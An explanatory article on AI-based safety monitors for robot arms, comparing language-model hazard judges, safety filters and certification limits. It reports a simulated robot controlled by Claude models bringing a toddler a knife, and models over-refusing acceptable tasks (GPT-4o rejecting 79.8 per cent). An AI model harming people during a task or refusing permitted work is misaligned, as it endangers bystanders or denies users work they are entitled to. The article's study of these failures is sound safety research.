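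The three language models tested matched human ratings of whether a pair of objects was risky in 27 to 29 of 30 cases. The planner weighs risk against path length, so it may accept some risk to avoid a long detour. In the laptop scene, the highest risk along the path fell only from 0.999 to 0.691, while the path grew from 0.68 to 0.91 m. With a banana near a hot stove, the highest risk fell from 0.361 to 0.083. These planning tests took place in simulation with no people present. The simulator supplied the name and position of every object, so the tests did not include recognition errors.

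The system in *Grounding Object-to-Object Hazard Reasoning into 3D Risk Fields for Task-Conditioned Safety* first decides whether to reject a task, such as putting a fork in a toaster. If it accepts the task, it lists pairs of objects to keep apart, such as "cup, laptop, avoid above", and builds a risk field from them. It checks the corners and faces of a box around the held object, because part of a cup can be above the laptop even when the centre of the gripper is not.

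The researchers compared seven AI models, each with an ordinary prompt and with a fixed set of safety functions to choose from. Four of the models gave these results:

| Model and method | Hazards missed | Acceptable tasks rejected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, ordinary prompt | 25.0% | 79.8% |
| GPT-4o, safety functions | 7.5% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, ordinary prompt | 0.7% | 10.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, safety functions | 23.6% | 0.8% |
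| GPT-6, ordinary prompt | 2.5% | 0% |
| GPT-6, safety functions | 3.8% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, safety functions | 60.3% | 9.3% |

With the safety functions, GPT-4o missed fewer hazards and rejected fewer acceptable tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro also rejected fewer acceptable tasks, but it missed many more hazards. A developer therefore cannot assume that switching to a newer model makes the monitor safer.

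In simulation, the system with GPT-4o completed 81.4 per cent of runs safely, compared with 51.7 per cent for simple obstacle avoidance. But half of the scenes contained no hazard. In the three scenes with a preventable hazard, the system averaged about 66 per cent, with 60 per cent in the laptop scene.

On a real arm, the system safely completed all five laptop runs and four of the five runs in which it carried a dripping steak. Five successes in five runs are still compatible with a true success rate as low as 55 per cent. The system used a single camera image taken at the start, and the researchers report no tests with people nearby.

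### Rules given in words

Users may want different rules in different rooms. In *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026) trained a filter that accepts a rule such as "avoid the milk box" while the robot is running. For each proposed movement, a neural network estimates the smallest safety margin the robot would reach if it made that movement and then moved as safely as possible. If the estimate is too low, the filter replaces the movement with one that has a higher estimated margin.

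In simulation with camera images, the filter reduced collisions with the named objects from 76 to 46 per cent of runs when the robot moved a block, and from 84 to 72 per cent when it wiped a table. But with the filter, the robot delivered the block in 40 per cent of runs instead of 100, and wiped up 6 per cent of the dirt instead of 62. Even when the simulator supplied exact object positions, the robot collided in 46 per cent of block-moving runs and 48 per cent of wiping runs, so better vision alone would not eliminate the collisions.

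The filter also blocked some harmless contact. When the robot was supposed to touch an object that the rule did not mention, it did so in 74 per cent of runs in the block scenes and 56 per cent in the wiping scenes. The rules covered only avoiding objects or picking up blocks in a set order, so the experiments give no evidence about spills or burns.

Tabbara and colleagues also asked 11 AI models to judge from camera images whether a rule had been broken. The most accurate overall, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, detected only 56.4 per cent of the violations. RoboBrain2.0-32B detected 85.6 per cent, but wrongly reported a violation in 64.4 per cent of the harmless scenes.

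### People and objects that move

A static map is of little use if someone puts a hand where the laptop was. In the September risk-field tests, querying a remote language model about a new pair of objects took about 2.1 s. In that time, an arm moving at 250 mm/s travels 53 cm and a walking person covers 3.4 m. The software can store answers about familiar pairs and retrieve them almost instantly, but it still has to track where the objects are.

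Park, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Model Already Knows*, avoid the slow query by reading the learned policy's internal signals. A few of these signals show which object the arm is heading for, and the filter treats everything else as an obstacle. The filter can keep up with moving obstacles, but avoiding collisions does not stop the arm from carrying a cup of water over a laptop.

Objects can also start to move because of the robot. In *Predictive Semantic Safety*, Kim, Fradi and colleagues (2026) used an AI model to predict falling fixtures and chains of objects knocking into each other. Their filter allows a movement only if a prepared escape manoeuvre would still avoid the objects' predicted positions. A simulated four-legged robot stayed safe in 99.3 per cent of runs, compared with 43.3 per cent for a filter that used only the obstacles' current positions. The result shows the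 benefit of prediction only for the kinds of event in the simulation.

### Why wider coverage costs reliability

A certified motion monitor is dependable largely because it uses a few simple signals. For example, two sensors on the same joint should give the same angle, and the controller can stop the arm if they disagree. There is no equally simple check for whether a clear liquid is water or drain cleaner.

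A scene-aware monitor covers more hazards because it interprets the scene, but any interpretation can be wrong, even when the monitor has good general knowledge. In *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026) found that Claude models nearly always responded safely to written scenarios but often misunderstood the same situations when controlling a simulated robot. Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. The tests were designed to provoke failures, so the figure does not estimate how often this would happen in a home.

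Small error rates also add up. *What "Safe Robot" Means* (Rachman, Lemon and Brady, 2026) points out that a robot that acts correctly 99 per cent of the time still makes 100 mistakes in 10,000 movements.

### What a performance level would demand

Performance level d allows fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours. Suppose a kitchen robot carries a hot drink past someone's hand once an hour, and its scene-aware monitor misses 3.8 per cent of hazards, as GPT-6 did with the safety functions. The monitor would fail 0.038 times an hour, or about once every 26 hours. That failure rate is 38,000 times the limit for level d.

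Most of these misses would not hurt anyone. If the arm passes over the hand in half of them and spills once in 1,000 passes, the rate of scalds is

$$0.038 \times 0.5 \times 0.001 = 0.000019 \text{ per hour}$$

This is still 19 times the ceiling. In the calculation, the monitor's result also depends on the learned policy and the gripper performing well, and nobody has certified either of them.

The monitor would have to miss fewer than one hazard in a million to meet the ceiling without that credit. Showing this the same way as for the dropped bolts would require testing about three million different hazardous scenes without a miss, which would take nearly a year at 10 seconds per scene.

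*Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees* (Thumm, Frei et al., 2026) gives an example of such evidence for a narrower problem. Its system uses cameras to predict where a person's joints will be over the next 0.4 s and surrounds each joint with a margin based on past prediction errors. The robot moves only if it can stop before its path meets one of these margins.

In recordings of one person, the researchers found 436 prediction failures. They replayed these in simulation at 265 billion random positions around a robot, and four led to a dangerous contact. From this they calculated, with 99.999 per cent confidence, that the system has at most 0.95 dangerous failures per million hours, just under the ceiling. The calculation assumes that a person is in the robot's path for 2.3 minutes of each hour. It also excludes recordings in which a body part moved faster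 than 2 m/s, so the result does not cover a sudden lunge.

Thumm and colleagues tested the system with a person beside a real Franka arm, and the arm always stopped before the person could reach it. However, they describe their failure rate as necessary but not sufficient for level d. ISO 13849-1 also requires a suitable arrangement of channels, automatic fault detection, protection against a single cause disabling both channels, and measures against design and software errors.

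*LLM-Guided Safety Agent for Edge Robotics with an ISO-Compliant Perception-Compute-Control Architecture* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype that turns written safety rules into conditions a computer can check. Its two channels process the scene independently, so the robot can remain protected if one processor fails.

Duplication helps less when the fault is a misreading of the scene. Two channels that each miss 3.8 per cent of hazards would both miss the same one only 0.14 per cent of the time if their errors were independent. But channels that run the same network on the same image make the same mistakes, so the rate stays at 3.8 per cent. Using different cameras and networks would reduce the overlap, though both channels could still misjudge a cup of boiling water without visible steam. Even 0.14 per cent is more than 1,400 times the ceiling in the hot-drink example.

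### Using the monitor only to tighten limits

A scene-aware monitor could still be useful without a performance level if it can only make the certified limits stricter. The permitted speed is then

$$v = \min(v_{certified},\, v_{scene})$$

If the camera fails or the model misses a knife, the certified limit still applies, and the robot is no more likely to exceed it than it would be without the monitor. In the earlier five-route kitchen example, certified limits removed 38.5 per cent of the risk. A scene-aware monitor that prevented half of the remaining risk from harmful objects and task-level errors would raise the reduction to 58 per cent.

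A stricter limit is not always safer, since a sudden stop can spill a drink or leave a pan on the heat. The monitor should therefore refuse dangerous tasks before the arm moves, and otherwise slow the arm or change its path. The monitor can also block so much harmless work that people switch it off, as most owners would if it performed as it did in the table-wiping results above.

An integrator also cannot count an uncertified monitor as the safeguard against a hazard that requires a performance level. If the risk assessment calls for performance level d protection against scalding, the integrator still has to provide it by some other means.

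Recognition can also be used to loosen a limit. In Fraunhofer's PROTECT project, a camera system distinguishes people from driverless vehicles so that a robot can keep its full speed near the vehicles. This saves time, but if the system mistakes a person for a vehicle, the robot fails to slow down. The camera system therefore needs to be as reliable as the speed reduction it controls.

### Certifying one narrow detector

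A manufacturer could certify a detector for one condition, such as whether the gripper is holding a blade, rather than a monitor that has to interpret a whole kitchen scene. The camera can be fixed in place under constant lighting, and testers can count the detector's errors. Fraunhofer IKS's *Dependable Person Detection* describes a similar process for detecting people, from safety requirements and data collection to performance tests and measures that limit the effect of errors.

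Some detectors are already certified. Invanta's *Safer industry thanks to AI* (2025) announced an AI camera that stops a machine when it detects a person in a danger zone. The camera is certified to safety integrity level 1, which allows up to ten times as many dangerous failures as performance level d. According to All About Industries, a 3D ultrasonic sensor called ADAR has reached level d, with fewer than 0.15 dangerous failures per million hours. Detecting blades is harder than the ultrasonic sensor's task, because a blade detector has to tell a bread knife from a spatula rather than only detect that something is there.

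Testing a blade detector to level d would still take millions of examples, and 1,000 video frames of the same knife do not count as 1,000 independent tests. Thumm and colleagues reduced their effective sample size for this reason.

A better design requires the detector to confirm that an object is safe. Each approved object could carry an electronic tag, and the arm could enter the handover area only after a reader detects one. An untagged knife or a broken reader would then stop the handover. The remaining danger is a tag on the wrong object, which is easier to control than every possible error in recognising a blade. However, the robot could not hand over anything its owner had not tagged, and boiling water would need a separate check because a tagged cup may hold anything.

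### Measures that need no recognition

Many hazards have simpler remedies, which change the objects or the task so that the robot does not have to recognise the danger.

| Measure | Example for the cup and the laptop | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the hazardous item | Keep laptops off the table where the robot serves drinks | Someone puts one there |
| Fixed tooling | Fit a gripper that can hold only one type of closed jug | Someone changes the gripper |
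| Lid | Use a cup that does not leak when it tips | Someone leaves the lid off |
| Human confirmation | Ask a person before carrying an open cup across the table | The person approves without looking |

The lid is probably the best choice here, because a sealed cup can tip over without wetting the laptop, even if no camera has recognised either object. The manufacturer could also shape the jug so that the gripper can lift it only when the lid is closed. ISO 12100 places design changes like these ahead of protective devices.

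Human confirmation is weaker because people get used to approving requests. If the robot asks 200 times a day and one request a week is dangerous, the owner sees about 1,400 requests for each dangerous one. Confirmation would be more effective if the robot asked only when it needed something from a locked knife drawer. The lock would trigger the request, so the robot wouldn't need image recognition to determine when to ask.

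Some manufacturers already restrict what a home robot may handle. Road to VR's *In-home Helper Robot 'NEO' Uses Remote VR Operators to Help with Chores* cites 1X's chief executive as saying that the company's Neo robot cannot pick up very heavy, hot or sharp things. Weak motors alone can enforce a weight limit, but a ban on hot or sharp objects needs a sensor, a reliable detector or an owner who keeps them out of the robot's reach.

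These restrictions reduce the flexibility that makes a learned policy attractive. A robot that carries only closed cups cannot serve soup in a bowl, and one without access to knives cannot help to chop vegetables. The loss is small for a robot that delivers drinks in a care home. The home can buy lidded cups, keep the robot out of the kitchen, and use a scene-aware monitor as an extra precaution in case someone hands the robot an open mug.
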